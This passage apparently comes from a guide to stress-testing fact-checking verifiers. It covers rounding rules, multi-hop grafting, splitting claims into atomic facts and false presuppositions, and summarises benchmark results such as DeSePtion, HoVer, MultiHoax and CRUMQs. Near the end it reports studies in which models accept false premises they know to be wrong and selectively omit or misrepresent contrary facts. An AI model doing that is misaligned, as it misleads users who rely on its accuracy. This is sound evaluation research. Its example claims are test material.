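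| Period | Unemployment was 3.5% in February 2020. | Unemployment averaged 3.5% over 2020. | Not enough information |
| Rounding | The rate was 3.46%. | The rate was 3.5%. | Supported |
| Inequality | The film grossed $24.9 million. | The film grossed more than $25 million. | Refuted |

In the bridge example, the claim and the evidence give different numbers for the same length, since 1,280 metres is about 4,200 feet. A claim of "1,280 feet" would be wrong even though it repeats the number in the evidence. Neither of Aarnes and Setty's studies tests unit conversion.

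The tax claim is a lightly reworded item from QuanTemp. The $794 is correct, but it's an average over the few households whose taxes would rise, and the claim applies it to families at that income in general. To catch the error, a verifier has to check which group the average describes. The unemployment claim has a similar problem, because one month's rate doesn't establish the average for the year.

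Rounding requires a rule about precision. A figure of 3.5% normally covers anything from 3.45% up to 3.55%, so 3.46% supports it. The same evidence would refute "3.50%", which is more precise. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a proposal for checking numbers in a language model's output, states such rules explicitly. A number can match exactly, after rounding to a set number of decimal places, or in another notation, such as "K" for thousand. Another rule allows some tolerance when a number is qualified by a word such as "about".

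Without a clear rule, models may be too strict as well as too lenient. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B often rejected claims for any rounding until the researchers changed the prompt to allow small differences. Harmless rounding also caused most of the "false" verdicts from a large Qwen3 model. The 2025 study found a similar problem with correct ranges. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off accepted 82.7% of unedited true claims, but only 43.9% after the number was replaced with a range around the right value. GPT-5's acceptance rate fell only from 76.2% to 73.4%.

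A verifier should compare a bound with the exact figure before rounding. If it first rounds a film's gross from $24.9 million to $25 million, it will wrongly accept the claim that the film grossed "at least $25 million". The unrounded figure does support "about $25 million". A good contrast set would include "about", "at least" and "more than" with the same number, so that only the claim's relation to the number changes.

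A tester should set the tolerance for dates in years or days. Percentages don't work for calendar years because year zero is an arbitrary starting point. For example, the 2025 recipe for "about" rounds years to the nearest decade, which would turn a film from 2016 into one from "about 2020". Few readers would accept that claim, even though the year changes by only 0.2%.

Restating dates in another form, such as an age, also requires calendar arithmetic. Suppose the evidence is that a director was born in December 1961 and his film came out in May 2016. Subtracting the years gives 55, but he was still 54 when the film came out.

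Software can catch some of these changes more reliably than a language model. *RAGShield* (2026), a system for checking government information, extracts numbers with fixed patterns and compares them with a registry, so it can detect a change from $15,000 to $15,500 without relying on a model to notice it. But comparing the figures exactly wouldn't catch the error in the tax claim, because $794 is the right number for a different group of people.

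## Adding a detail that needs a second source

In multi-hop grafting, the tester adds a detail to a claim so that checking it requires another page. A hop is one step of inference that needs its own piece of evidence. "The Nice Guys is a 2016 action comedy film" takes one hop, because the film's page confirms it. "The Nice Guys is a 2016 action comedy film directed by the writer of Lethal Weapon" takes two, because the film's page names the director, Shane Black, and Black's page lists what he wrote. The claim doesn't name Black, so a verifier has to find his name on the film's page before looking him up.

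Grafting is easy to confuse with joining two statements or replacing a name with a description.

| Edit | Before | After | What the verifier must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | The Nice Guys came out in 2016. | The Nice Guys came out in 2016 and is an action comedy. | Check the two parts, in any order |
| Grafting | The Nice Guys came out in 2016. | The Nice Guys, directed by the writer of Lethal Weapon, came out in 2016. | Check the year, find the director, then check what that person wrote |
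| Description for a name | Shane Black wrote Lethal Weapon. | The director of The Nice Guys wrote Lethal Weapon. | Work out who the description fits, then check the original claim |

The grafted claim is true only if one person did two things, and either part can be true or false independently of the other. A graft adds an assertion that may be false, whereas replacing an entity with a description keeps the verdict the same as long as the description fits only that entity and the evidence identifies that entity.

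### How DeSePtion grafted its claims

Hidey and colleagues wrote their grafted claims by hand, starting from FEVER's development set:

1. Choose a claim whose evidence comes from a single Wikipedia page and mentions another entity with its own page.
2. Take a fact from that entity's page.
3. Attach the fact to the claim as a phrase about the entity.
4. Label the new claim using both pages.

One result was the supported claim "Goosebumps was directed by Rob Letterman the person who co-wrote Shark Tale". This claim is easier than the one about a Danish screenwriter because it names Letterman, so a verifier can look up the film and the man separately, as it would for a conjunction. DeSePtion counts both claims as multi-hop, so its results mix claims whose two pages can be looked up separately with claims where the verifier needs one page to find the other.

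A program made each conjunction by joining two FEVER claims about the same subject. The new claim is labelled supported if both parts are supported, refuted if at least one part is refuted, and "not enough information" otherwise. This rule can mislabel compositionally infeasible claims, whose parts can't all be true at once. If the evidence doesn't mention where a film was shot, "shot entirely in Rome" and "shot entirely in Paris" are each labelled "not enough information", and so is their conjunction, even though it must be false.

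The full set has 1,000 claims: 417 with multiple propositions, 313 about time and 270 with altered words or ambiguous names. The table gives the average failure rate of the FEVER 2.0 contest's systems, grouped by the claims' correct verdict. For supported and refuted claims, a system also failed if it didn't return the right evidence.

| Type of claim | Number | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
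|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 129 | No claims | 55% | 63% |
| Multi-hop graft | 287 | 88% | 93% | 50% |
| Unverifiable addition | 50 | No claims | No claims | 50% |
| Date manipulation | 258 | 59% | 80% | 46% |
| Multi-hop comparison of dates | 55 | 98% | 98% | 29% |
| Entity disambiguation | 46 | 50% | No claims | No claims |
| Word substitution | 174 | 70% | 70% | 38% |

(The counts add up to 999. They match the three totals, to within one claim, only if the unverifiable additions count as lexical, although the paper describes them under multiple propositions.)

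Supported and refuted grafts were among the hardest claims in the set, but the 50% failure rate on unsettled grafts suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding the evidence. A verifier that misses the second page may well answer "not enough information", which would be correct for an unsettled graft, but only by luck. An earlier FEVER system by two of the same researchers found all the evidence for 86% of claims that needed one sentence, 17% of those that needed two and 3% of those that needed more.

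Hidey and colleagues then built a verifier for such claims, using BERT and a component that selects pieces of evidence in sequence. On grafted claims, it found the gold evidence 45.35% of the time, compared with 29.07% for their baseline, but its label accuracy was only 33.72%, compared with the baseline's 55.81%. They suspect that it learned patterns in the claims or labels instead of how claims relate to evidence. The baseline may also have answered "not enough information" more often, which is the correct label for about a third of the grafts.

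On multi-hop comparisons of dates, both systems got only 3.33% of labels right. One claim was that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup was born before the tournament was first held. The new verifier found the right pages, for Bobby Orr and the tournament, but failed to infer that his birth year, 1948, came before 1976.

### Up to four pages

*HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) is a much larger set of 26,171 claims that take up to four Wikipedia pages to check. People wrote the claims from questions and answers in HotpotQA, a collection of questions written to need two pages. Annotators then lengthened some claims by replacing names with descriptions.

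One original claim is that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for the 2006 model year, in a NASCAR racing series. Replacing "Patrick Carpentier" with "the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season" means a third page is needed to check the claim. Replacing "Ford Fusion" with "the model of car Trevor Bayne drives" adds a fourth.

HoVer merges "refuted" and "not enough information" into "not supported", because annotators couldn't reliably separate them. In a sample of 100 claims, a new annotator's label matched the majority's on 63% of claims when there were three possible verdicts and 90% when there were two. One difficult claim was that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director. Evidence about a 2010 film by Christopher Nolan, who is English, doesn't refute it, because Bale could have made another film that year. A tester can avoid this problem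 by naming the film in the claim.

Here are the results by number of pages. The search figures cover supported claims only.

| Measure | Two pages | Three pages | Four pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-matching search finds every page in its top 100 | 80.0% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| BERT's label accuracy, gold evidence supplied | 79.8% | 83.5% | 78.6% |
| BERT's label accuracy, claim only | 57.5% | 67.7% | 63.6% |
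| People's label accuracy, gold evidence supplied | 92.6% | 88.4% | 87.2% |

Evidence was far harder to find when it was spread over more pages, but BERT's accuracy barely changed when it was given the gold evidence. This doesn't show that BERT could follow long chains, because a baseline that saw only the claim did better on the longer claims. BERT's advantage over that baseline shrank from 22 points for claims needing two pages to about 15 for those needing three or four.

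One version of the complete system labelled 73.7% of claims correctly using evidence from its own search. Only 14.5% of claims got both the right label and at least one supporting fact from every page. People scored 81% on a sample of 100. Researchers still use the test set, for instance in *ClaimPKG* (2025), a method that checks claims against a knowledge graph.

### Longer chains in search engines

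Hu and colleagues added longer chains of linked details to Wikipedia statements and gave the extended statements to search engines and language models. One chain leads from the O2 Arena to its sponsor, then to the sponsor's industry, and ends with a false location for the parent company's headquarters. These multi-hop extensions caused errors on 43.2% of items that the systems had first answered correctly, compared with 36.6% for a single added detail.

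The longer chains did more damage in seven of the eight configurations tested. For GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, the rate rose from 23.7% to 36.2%. Gemini Pro was the exception, and its rate fell from 39.6% to 32.7%. Longer chains also make longer sentences with more places for an error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of hops.

Some systems found the fact that exposed the error but confirmed the claim anyway. One question asked whether FPX had won the 2019 League of Legends World Championship in Busan. Bing answered yes, confirming the win but overlooking the false city, and then correctly placed the final in Paris. In a sample of 200 wrong answers across all the kinds of edit in the study, 32% contradicted themselves.

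### Right answers without connected facts

A system may not have to combine two pages to answer a question that was written to need both. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) showed this with HotpotQA in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*. In one version of the test, each question comes with two relevant paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve was set up to protect. A system is meant to find the reserve, learn that it protects bonobos, and then look up their former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a system can find the answer there without using the paragraph about the reserve.

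To measure how common this is, Min and colleagues built a BERT model that reads each paragraph separately, so it cannot combine them, and returns the answer from the most promising one. It scored 67.08 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 100, while the best systems at the time scored just under 70. On a sample of 200 questions, people scored 87.37 with all ten paragraphs and 82.06 without one of the gold paragraphs.

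Min and colleagues also examined 100 questions in which one entity links the two gold paragraphs:

- 27 did need more than one hop.
- 35 had weak distractors, such as the bonobo question's irrelevant paragraphs.
- 26 contained redundant clues. One asks who founded Kaiser Ventures and adds that he was a famous shipbuilder, but the company had only one founder.
- 8 were ordinary one-hop questions, and the other 4 had faulty or ambiguous answers.

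Harder distractor paragraphs, chosen because they fooled the model, lowered its score to 46.84, but training on similar paragraphs brought it back to 60.10.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, devised a test for any model. They call the fault disconnected reasoning: the model finds or uses each fact without reference to the others. For a question with two supporting facts, their probe works as follows:

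1. Remove one fact and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Put that fact back, remove the other, and record the new answer and confidence.
3. Keep the more confident answer. If it is correct, the model could have answered without connecting the facts.

Suppose the question is which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. If only one passage gives a country's date of independence, a model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War started. With more than two facts, the probe tries every way of dividing them into two groups, so four facts give seven divisions. It counts the item as cheatable if any division succeeds.

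XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but Trivedi and colleagues attribute only 17.5 of those points to combining facts. The model could have scored the other 54.4 without combining facts, though it may still have combined them when it had both facts available. The 17.5 is therefore best read as the part of the score that shortcuts can't explain.

They also changed the test by adding copies of each question with a supporting fact missing. A model gets credit only if it recognises that those copies lack enough evidence. This lowered the score a model could get through disconnected reasoning by 19 points.

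The same idea works for verifiers. If claim c needs evidence e₁ and e₂ together, then V(c, {e₁, e₂}) should be "supported", and both V(c, {e₁}) and V(c, {e₂}) should be "not enough information". This pattern may not hold for refuted claims, because one page may be enough to refute them. If a grafted claim gives the wrong year for The Nice Guys, the film's page refutes it whether or not the verifier is also given Black's page.

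A tester can check the items in a similar way before testing any model. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, has 1,212 pairs of claims built from two-premise chains. It removes each premise in turn to check whether the annotated justification still follows.

### CRUMQs

Removing evidence works less well when a language model can supply the missing fact from its training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) address this in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* by writing questions about recent articles that are unlikely to be in models' training data.

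The questions, called CRUMQs, start from an existing document collection. A program gathers news and research articles on the same topics, splits both the articles and the collection into passages, and groups the passages in sets of two to six, each with at least one from outside the collection. Llama 3.3 70B then writes questions that draw on several passages. Automatic checks discard questions that the original collection can answer, that take the wrong number of hops, or that fail quality tests, such as whether they have only one correct answer. This left 3,048 questions.

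To measure cheatability, the researchers ran the probe from Trivedi and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They divided each model's F1 score on the probe by its score with all the passages supplied. The ratio reached 96.7% on MultiHop-RAG, an earlier test built from news, but no more than 23.6% on CRUMQs.

The main claim is a reduction of up to 81.0%. The drop from 96.7% to 23.6% is a relative reduction of about 76%, so the larger figure presumably comes from one model or task.

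A low ratio is good evidence that shortcuts don't work, but it is less informative when the full score is also low. Even with every passage supplied, no model's answers scored above 31.9 on CRUMQs, compared with up to 84.4 on MultiHop-RAG. Some of the questions may be faulty, since the same Llama model wrote and checked them and people reviewed only a subset. The probe also didn't cover GPT-5, which was used only in a separate test on unanswerable questions.

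### Splitting a claim into atomic facts

Verifiers can also split a complicated claim into short statements called atomic facts. *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, classifies the claim as supported if the document entails every part and unsupported otherwise.

This method can fail when two people share a name, as in the Steve McQueen biography, or when the claim leaves a person unnamed. Suppose the evidence is that Peter Yates directed Bullitt and that Phillip D'Antoni was the sole producer of The French Connection.

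| Statement | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Bullitt's director was a man who produced The French Connection. | Refuted |
| Bullitt's director was a man. | Supported |
| A man produced The French Connection. | Supported |

Let D(x) mean that x is a man who directed Bullitt, and P(x) that x is a man who produced The French Connection. The claim is ∃x [D(x) ∧ P(x)], but its parts establish only ∃x D(x) ∧ ∃y P(y), where ∃x means "there is an x such that". The parts can both be true when x and y are different people, and the claim is false because they are.

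Language models also make such errors on their own. In one of Chiang and Lee's examples, Llama 2 13B wrote a biography of "Dick Hanley" that combined a swimmer's birth year with the death date of a man from American football. The biography scores 100% on FActScore, a 2023 measure based on atomic facts.

Splitting can also lose the order of events. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had GPT-4o mini rewrite summaries of books and television episodes with the same events in a different order. In one story, a man is violent before his partner leaves him and goes out with someone else. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to provoke the violence, and the account is false even though each event happened.

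They made four such versions of each of 1,303 summaries and measured how well verifiers distinguished them from the originals, using the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o mini scored 64.23% when it judged the whole text, which was weak but the best of any existing method they tested. When it checked atomic facts through FActScore instead, it scored 50.45%, so splitting the text reduced it to roughly the level of guessing. The comparison doesn't include models newer than the Qwen3 family of 2025.

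*FACTOID* (Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues, 2025) discusses the claim that the Obama administration shut down the Amber Alert programme because of the October 2013 government shutdown. It argues that splitting this claim makes it unclear which shutdown caused the other. But one of the three parts still states that the government shutdown was the cause, so the example doesn't count against splitting.

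Poor splitting can also make a verifier reject a true claim. An example in CLATTER's prompt splits "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into parts that include "the doors are paint". No sensible document would support that statement, so the verifier would reject the whole claim under the all-parts rule.

### Keeping the link

One remedy is to make each part understandable on its own, which researchers call decontextualisation. *FactReasoner* (2025) tells a language model to replace pronouns with proper names, and Gunjal and Durrett's *Molecular facts* (2024), cited in *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), proposes criteria for such rewriting. This helps when the text gives the name somewhere, but the Bullitt claim never names the director, and FactReasoner's instructions forbid adding information from outside the text.

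It is also not enough to check that the parts cover everything in the claim, as *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) requires. The two statements about *Bullitt* and *The French Connection* contain every detail of the original except the requirement that the same man fit both. The study's prompt also asks for independent facts, which encourages this kind of loss.

Other methods keep some of the relations between facts. D-FActScore, Chiang and Lee's revision of FActScore, handles people who share a name by using one Wikipedia page for each apparent person. A biography of "John Hemming" that mixes three people scores 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore. In human annotations of biographies by Llama 2 13B and Tulu 2 13B, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower than FActScore.

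DoveScore, from Zheng and colleagues, checks both events and their order. It scored over 8% higher than earlier methods that split the text. The best of those had scored 56.63%, so DoveScore probably performs only about as well as GPT-4o mini reading the whole text.

*TriQua* (2026) represents facts as relation triplets, such as "Yates, directed, Bullitt", and can attach qualifiers to preserve context such as dates and places. Even with qualifiers, a verifier has to establish that two triplets concern the same person.

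*Fact in Fragments* (2025) attributes part of the problem to static splitting, which uses fixed rules or a single prompt and doesn't adapt to how the parts of a claim depend on each other. For the Bullitt claim, a verifier could instead find that Yates directed the film and only then write the next statement to check, "Peter Yates produced The French Connection," which the evidence refutes. This order preserves the link, but if the verifier gets the director wrong, it will then check a claim about the wrong person.

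## Slipping in a false assumption

In presupposition injection, the tester adds a false assumption to a claim or question whose main point is something else. The earlier claim about the sequel to The Nice Guys is an example, since it states only the sequel's genre and presupposes that the sequel exists.

### The projection test

Linguists find presuppositions with a test called projection. A presupposition survives when someone negates the sentence, turns it into a question or puts it after "if":

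- The sequel to The Nice Guys is not an action comedy.
- Is the sequel to The Nice Guys an action comedy?
- If the sequel to The Nice Guys is an action comedy, Ryan Gosling is probably in it.

None of these sentences asserts that the sequel is an action comedy, but all three still assume that it exists. "The Nice Guys has a sequel, and it is an action comedy" asserts both the sequel's existence and its genre. Asking "Is it true that The Nice Guys has a sequel and that it is an action comedy?" leaves open whether there is a sequel.

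The test has exceptions. A speaker can cancel the assumption, as in "The sequel isn't an action comedy, because there is no sequel." An "if" clause can also remove it. "If The Nice Guys has a sequel, the sequel is an action comedy" doesn't commit the speaker to the existence of a sequel. A tester therefore has to run the test on the finished claim.

Certain words and constructions, known as triggers, introduce presuppositions. Here are six ways to slip in the same falsehood.

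| Trigger | Example | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description | The sequel to The Nice Guys is an action comedy. | There is a sequel. |
| Factive verb | Shane Black regrets that The Nice Guys got a sequel. | It got a sequel. |
| Change-of-state verb | Shane Black has stopped making sequels to The Nice Guys. | He used to make them. |
| "Again" | Shane Black is making a sequel to The Nice Guys again. | He has made one before. |
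| Cleft | It was Shane Black who directed a sequel to The Nice Guys. | Somebody directed one. |
| Wh-question | When did The Nice Guys get a sequel? | It got one at some point. |

The choice of trigger can affect the result. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, combined 23 German triggers with three sentence forms, likely and unlikely events, and eight pairings of politicians and parties. The resulting 1,104 questions each assumed that a politician had been active at a rival party's conference. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rejected the assumption 84.08% of the time, and Mistral 7B only 2.44%. GPT-4o accepted it more often when the trigger was a factive verb.

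### Refuted, or neither true nor false?

Suppose the evidence shows that The Nice Guys has no sequel. What is the correct verdict on the claim "The sequel to The Nice Guys is an action comedy"?

Bertrand Russell's answer, from his 1905 paper *On Denoting*, is that the claim is false. His own example was "The present King of France is bald." On his analysis, a sentence with "the" makes three assertions at once. Let S(x) mean that x is a sequel to The Nice Guys, and A(x) that x is an action comedy. The claim then becomes

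∃x [S(x) ∧ ∀y (S(y) → y = x) ∧ A(x)]

The formula means that there is exactly one sequel and it is an action comedy. (∀y means "for every y".) Nothing satisfies S, so the whole claim is false.

P. F. Strawson disagreed in *On Referring* (1950). He held that a speaker who uses "the king of France" presupposes that there is a king rather than asserting it. If there is no king, the question of whether the sentence is true or false doesn't arise.

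| What the evidence establishes | Verdict following Russell | Verdict following Strawson |
|---|---|---|
| The only sequel is an action comedy. | Supported | Supported |
| The only sequel is a western. | Refuted | Refuted |
| Nothing about a sequel | Not enough information | Not enough information |
| There is no sequel. | Refuted | Neither true nor false, so none of the three fits |

The two philosophers disagree only about the last row. A tester who follows Strawson and has only three verdicts would probably choose "not enough information" there. That is misleading, because there is enough evidence to show that the claim rests on a mistake. A fourth verdict, such as "false assumption", would be better.

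Testers have to state their labelling rule because the choice can decide the score. A verifier that answers "refuted" to 100 such claims scores 100% if the testers follow Russell's rule and label them "refuted", but 0% if they label them "not enough information".

Negation creates ambiguity even for a tester who follows Russell. "The sequel to The Nice Guys is not an action comedy" can mean that there is no single sequel of that genre, which is true because the film has no sequel. It can also mean that there is a single sequel and it belongs to another genre, which is false. If a program negates a refuted claim like this one and automatically relabels it "supported", the new label is correct only on the first reading, but most readers would probably choose the second.

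Strawson's rule also has awkward cases. He later accepted that a sentence can seem false if the nonexistent thing it mentions isn't its topic. "Ryan Gosling starred in the sequel to The Nice Guys" is about Gosling rather than the nonexistent sequel, and many people would call it false.

### Building an item and its controls

To build an item, the tester alters a fact that the evidence establishes and embeds the altered version as background. The main point should be true, so that only the assumption can make the claim false. In the evidence used earlier, Peter Yates directed Bullitt, Phillip D'Antoni produced it and Steve McQueen played the lead. Changing the director and putting the new name in a "when" clause gives the false-assumption claim below, and the other three claims are its controls. The verdicts follow the rule that a false assumption makes a claim false.

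| Item | Claim | Verdict | What an error suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood alone | Phillip D'Antoni directed Bullitt. | Refuted | The verifier doesn't know the fact or has misread the evidence. |
| Open assertion | Phillip D'Antoni directed Bullitt, and Steve McQueen played the lead. | Refuted | The verifier struggles with a claim that has two parts. |
| False assumption | Steve McQueen played the lead when Phillip D'Antoni directed Bullitt. | Refuted | If it passes the two items above, the verifier accepts what a claim takes for granted. |
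| True assumption | Steve McQueen played the lead when Peter Yates directed Bullitt. | Supported | The verifier rejects assumptions by reflex. |

The open assertion matters most for measuring the effect of presupposition. It contains the same falsehood and the same true statement as the false-assumption claim, so a difference in accuracy between them comes from how the sentence presents the falsehood. A difference between the false-assumption claim and the falsehood alone could also come from the claim's extra length or its second fact.

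Sieker and colleagues cite experiments in which human readers processed presupposed information faster and less critically than asserted information.

### The early question sets

Most research on false presuppositions uses questions instead of claims. This avoids much of the dispute about verdicts, because the right response is to point out the mistake. Three collections appeared in 2023:

- FalseQA, by Shengding Hu and colleagues, contains obviously absurd questions, such as how many eyes the sun has.
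- CREPE, by Xinyan Yu and colleagues, uses real questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One asks how power plants store current, which they don't. About a quarter of the questions have a false presupposition.
- (QA)², by Najoung Kim and colleagues, uses real search-engine queries, some with sound assumptions and some with questionable ones.

*MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) points out weaknesses in all three. Newer models handle the absurd questions easily, and CREPE covers mostly science and technology. Some false assumptions in (QA)² can later become true, such as the one in a question asking when a season of the cartoon Steven Universe is coming to the streaming service Hulu. A tester can prevent this by putting a date in the question.

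Syn-QA² (2024) creates false-assumption questions by changing an entity in a database fact, and pairs each question with one whose assumption is true. Changing entities can produce absurd questions, such as one about the year in which Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe.

### MultiHoax

MultiHoax hides the false assumption behind two or more reasoning hops. One question asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. A model has to identify those Games as Rio 2016, and then detect that no Iranian won that class. The only Iranian to win a freestyle gold in Rio was Hassan Yazdani, at 74 kg, and his name is one of the answer options.

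The set has 700 questions, ten for each combination of seven countries (China, France, Germany, Iran, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten subjects, including food, religion, sports and history. Claude 3.5 Haiku drafted the questions from Wikipedia pages. One reviewer selected and often rewrote the drafts, and another checked that each question contained a falsehood.

In February 2025, Shafiei and colleagues ran a test in which each question had three plausible answers and the option "I do not know", which counted as correct. Models that chose this option then had to give the reason, either a lack of knowledge or an error in the question.

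| Model | Chose "I do not know" | Score for recognising a false question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 46% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 29% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 5% | 6% |

On the first measure, four of the six models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. Evidently, they more often gave a plausible name than an admission of ignorance.

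The second measure is harder to interpret. If it is a share of the "I do not know" answers, Claude recognised the falsehood in only about 11% of all questions. It can't be the share of all 700 questions on which a model both chose "I do not know" and gave the right reason, because GPT-4o's figure would then be at most 23%.

Every question in MultiHoax has a false assumption, so a model that always chose "I do not know" would score 100% on the first measure. A matching set of questions without false assumptions would expose such a model. The models tested are all old now, so the low scores don't describe current ones.

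### Does presupposing anything raise the risk?

In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for 17 linguistic features in 369,837 existing queries, rather than editing queries to add a feature. They measured which features accompanied wrong answers from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They gave the model six paraphrases of each query and classed the query as risky if at least four answers counted as hallucinations.

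Queries with a presupposition had only 5.8% higher odds of being in a riskier class (odds ratio 1.058), after adjusting for the other features. The odds ratio was 2.382 for lack of specificity and 0.331 for answerability (whether the query has a clear answer). For a query with a 20% chance of being risky, these three ratios would change the chance to about 21%, 37% and 8%, respectively.

The study's feature records whether a question contains a presupposition, not whether the presupposition is false, so the result doesn't show that false assumptions are harmless. Nearly every question presupposes something. "When did The Nice Guys come out?" presupposes that the film came out, which causes no trouble. The result is a good reason not to treat the presence of a trigger alone as a warning sign.

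### Not knowing, and knowing but answering anyway

A model may accept a false assumption because it doesn't know the fact. To check for this, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked models about German parties' policies in two ways. They used direct questions about whether a party held a position, and loaded questions that took the wrong position for granted, such as whether voters had found out about it.

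Llama 3 8B answered 51.4% of the direct questions correctly, about the same as guessing, so many of its failures could be due to a lack of knowledge. GPT-4o answered 76.5% correctly but rejected only 38.1% of the false assumptions. Even when it answered all six direct questions about a policy correctly, it rejected the assumption in all three attempts only 52.69% of the time. That is much worse than its 84.08% on the politicians at rival conferences, probably because those events were deliberately far-fetched, whereas the model has to recall a party's policy.

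GPT-4o also did better on direct questions when the correct answer was "yes" (89.5% right) than when it was "no" (63.6%). A tester who asked only questions with "yes" answers would overestimate what the model knew, so the direct-question control needs both kinds.

Newer models can also go along with a false statement even when they have the correct information. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false statements, first alone and then inside an ordinary work request. Four of the results follow.

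| Model | Corrected when alone | Corrected inside a request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

These drops reflect more than presupposition. The requests also told the model what to produce and discouraged unrequested comments, so a model that didn't mention the falsehood was partly following instructions. Chen and colleagues also tried up to ten versions of each request and counted how many it took to make a model comply, which suggests the figures are closer to a worst case than to the result of a single request. Removing the instruction against unrequested comments would show how much of the drop comes from presenting the falsehood as background.

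They also looked inside Qwen3.5-9B and found that false words had about the same surprisal in both settings (a correlation of 0.96). They conclude that the model detects the error but doesn't act on it. The model's behaviour is better evidence for this than the correlation, because rare words would have high surprisal in both settings even if the model hadn't detected the error.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) varied how strongly a request assumed a claim. For the claim that vitamin C cures colds, a neutral request might be "Does vitamin C cure colds?", a stronger one "Which studies show that vitamin C cures colds?", and the strongest "Write a report with citations to prove that vitamin C cures colds." The study tested models available in December 2025 on about 13,000 claims.

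With reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims, averaged over all five strengths. For the strongest requests, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. But prompts at the two strongest levels request a supportive article instead of an answer, so they change the task as well as the assumption. Reasoning helped a little, raising the share of false claims disputed from 68.6% to 73.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 63.3% to 68.3% for GPT-5 Mini.

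Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3 32B supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model's reasoning expressed doubt. In 43%, the model picked only supportive facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented them.

A model can also avoid the assumption without correcting it. *PHRBench* (2026) sorts responses by whether the model accepts a false premise, works around it, or identifies and corrects it. Most models mainly accepted the premise or worked around it, although larger models corrected it more often. Working around the premise isn't enough for a verifier, because its verdict would still leave the false assumption unmentioned.

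### Correcting true assumptions by reflex

The obvious remedy is to tell a model to look for false assumptions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested this on 240 CREPE questions, half of which had no false assumption. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B never explicitly challenged a false assumption. When the prompt asked it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the questions that had one, but also 57% of those that didn't. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 76% and 78%, respectively.

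The discrimination formula given earlier yields a d′ of about 0.47 for Llama and slightly below zero for Qwen. The instruction made both models challenge more questions, but Qwen couldn't tell sound questions from unsound ones. If the test had included only questions with false assumptions, the rise from 0% to 76% would have looked like a success.

Wagner then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to predict which questions were unsound, and used the challenging prompt only on the 35% it rated most likely to be unsound. Llama challenged 42% of the unsound questions and 14% of the sound ones. It caught fewer false assumptions but distinguished unsound questions from sound ones better, with d′ rising to about 0.88. Both models are small and date from 2024, and larger ones may judge assumptions better without this help.

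### When a verifier splits the claim

A verifier that breaks a claim into short statements can miss a false presupposition if it extracts only the main point. For example, it might reduce "Steve McQueen played the lead when Phillip D'Antoni directed Bullitt" to "Steve McQueen played the lead in Bullitt". The evidence supports that statement, so the verifier accepts the claim without checking who directed the film.

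A more thorough program also writes out the background assumption, "Phillip D'Antoni directed Bullitt", which the evidence refutes. If every part must be true, the verifier then rejects the whole claim. This follows Russell, because it treats the assumption as one more assertion. A verifier that followed Strawson would have to record which statements were assumptions and return a different verdict when one of them was false.

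Definite descriptions need rewriting too. "The sequel is an action comedy" is already a short statement, but it still assumes that a sequel exists. The program has to add "The Nice Guys has a sequel" as a separate statement. If the original claim is negated, the program must keep this added statement positive, because the negated claim still makes the same assumption.

Writing out the assumptions is useful only if the verifier can judge them. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested this judgment alone by supplying assumptions already written out. It used Syn-QA² and Cancer-Myth, a set of patient questions written by a language model and checked by doctors. The figures for true assumptions show how often the verifier accepted them.

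| Checker and evidence | Syn-QA²: false rejected | Syn-QA²: true accepted | Cancer-Myth: false rejected | Cancer-Myth: true accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
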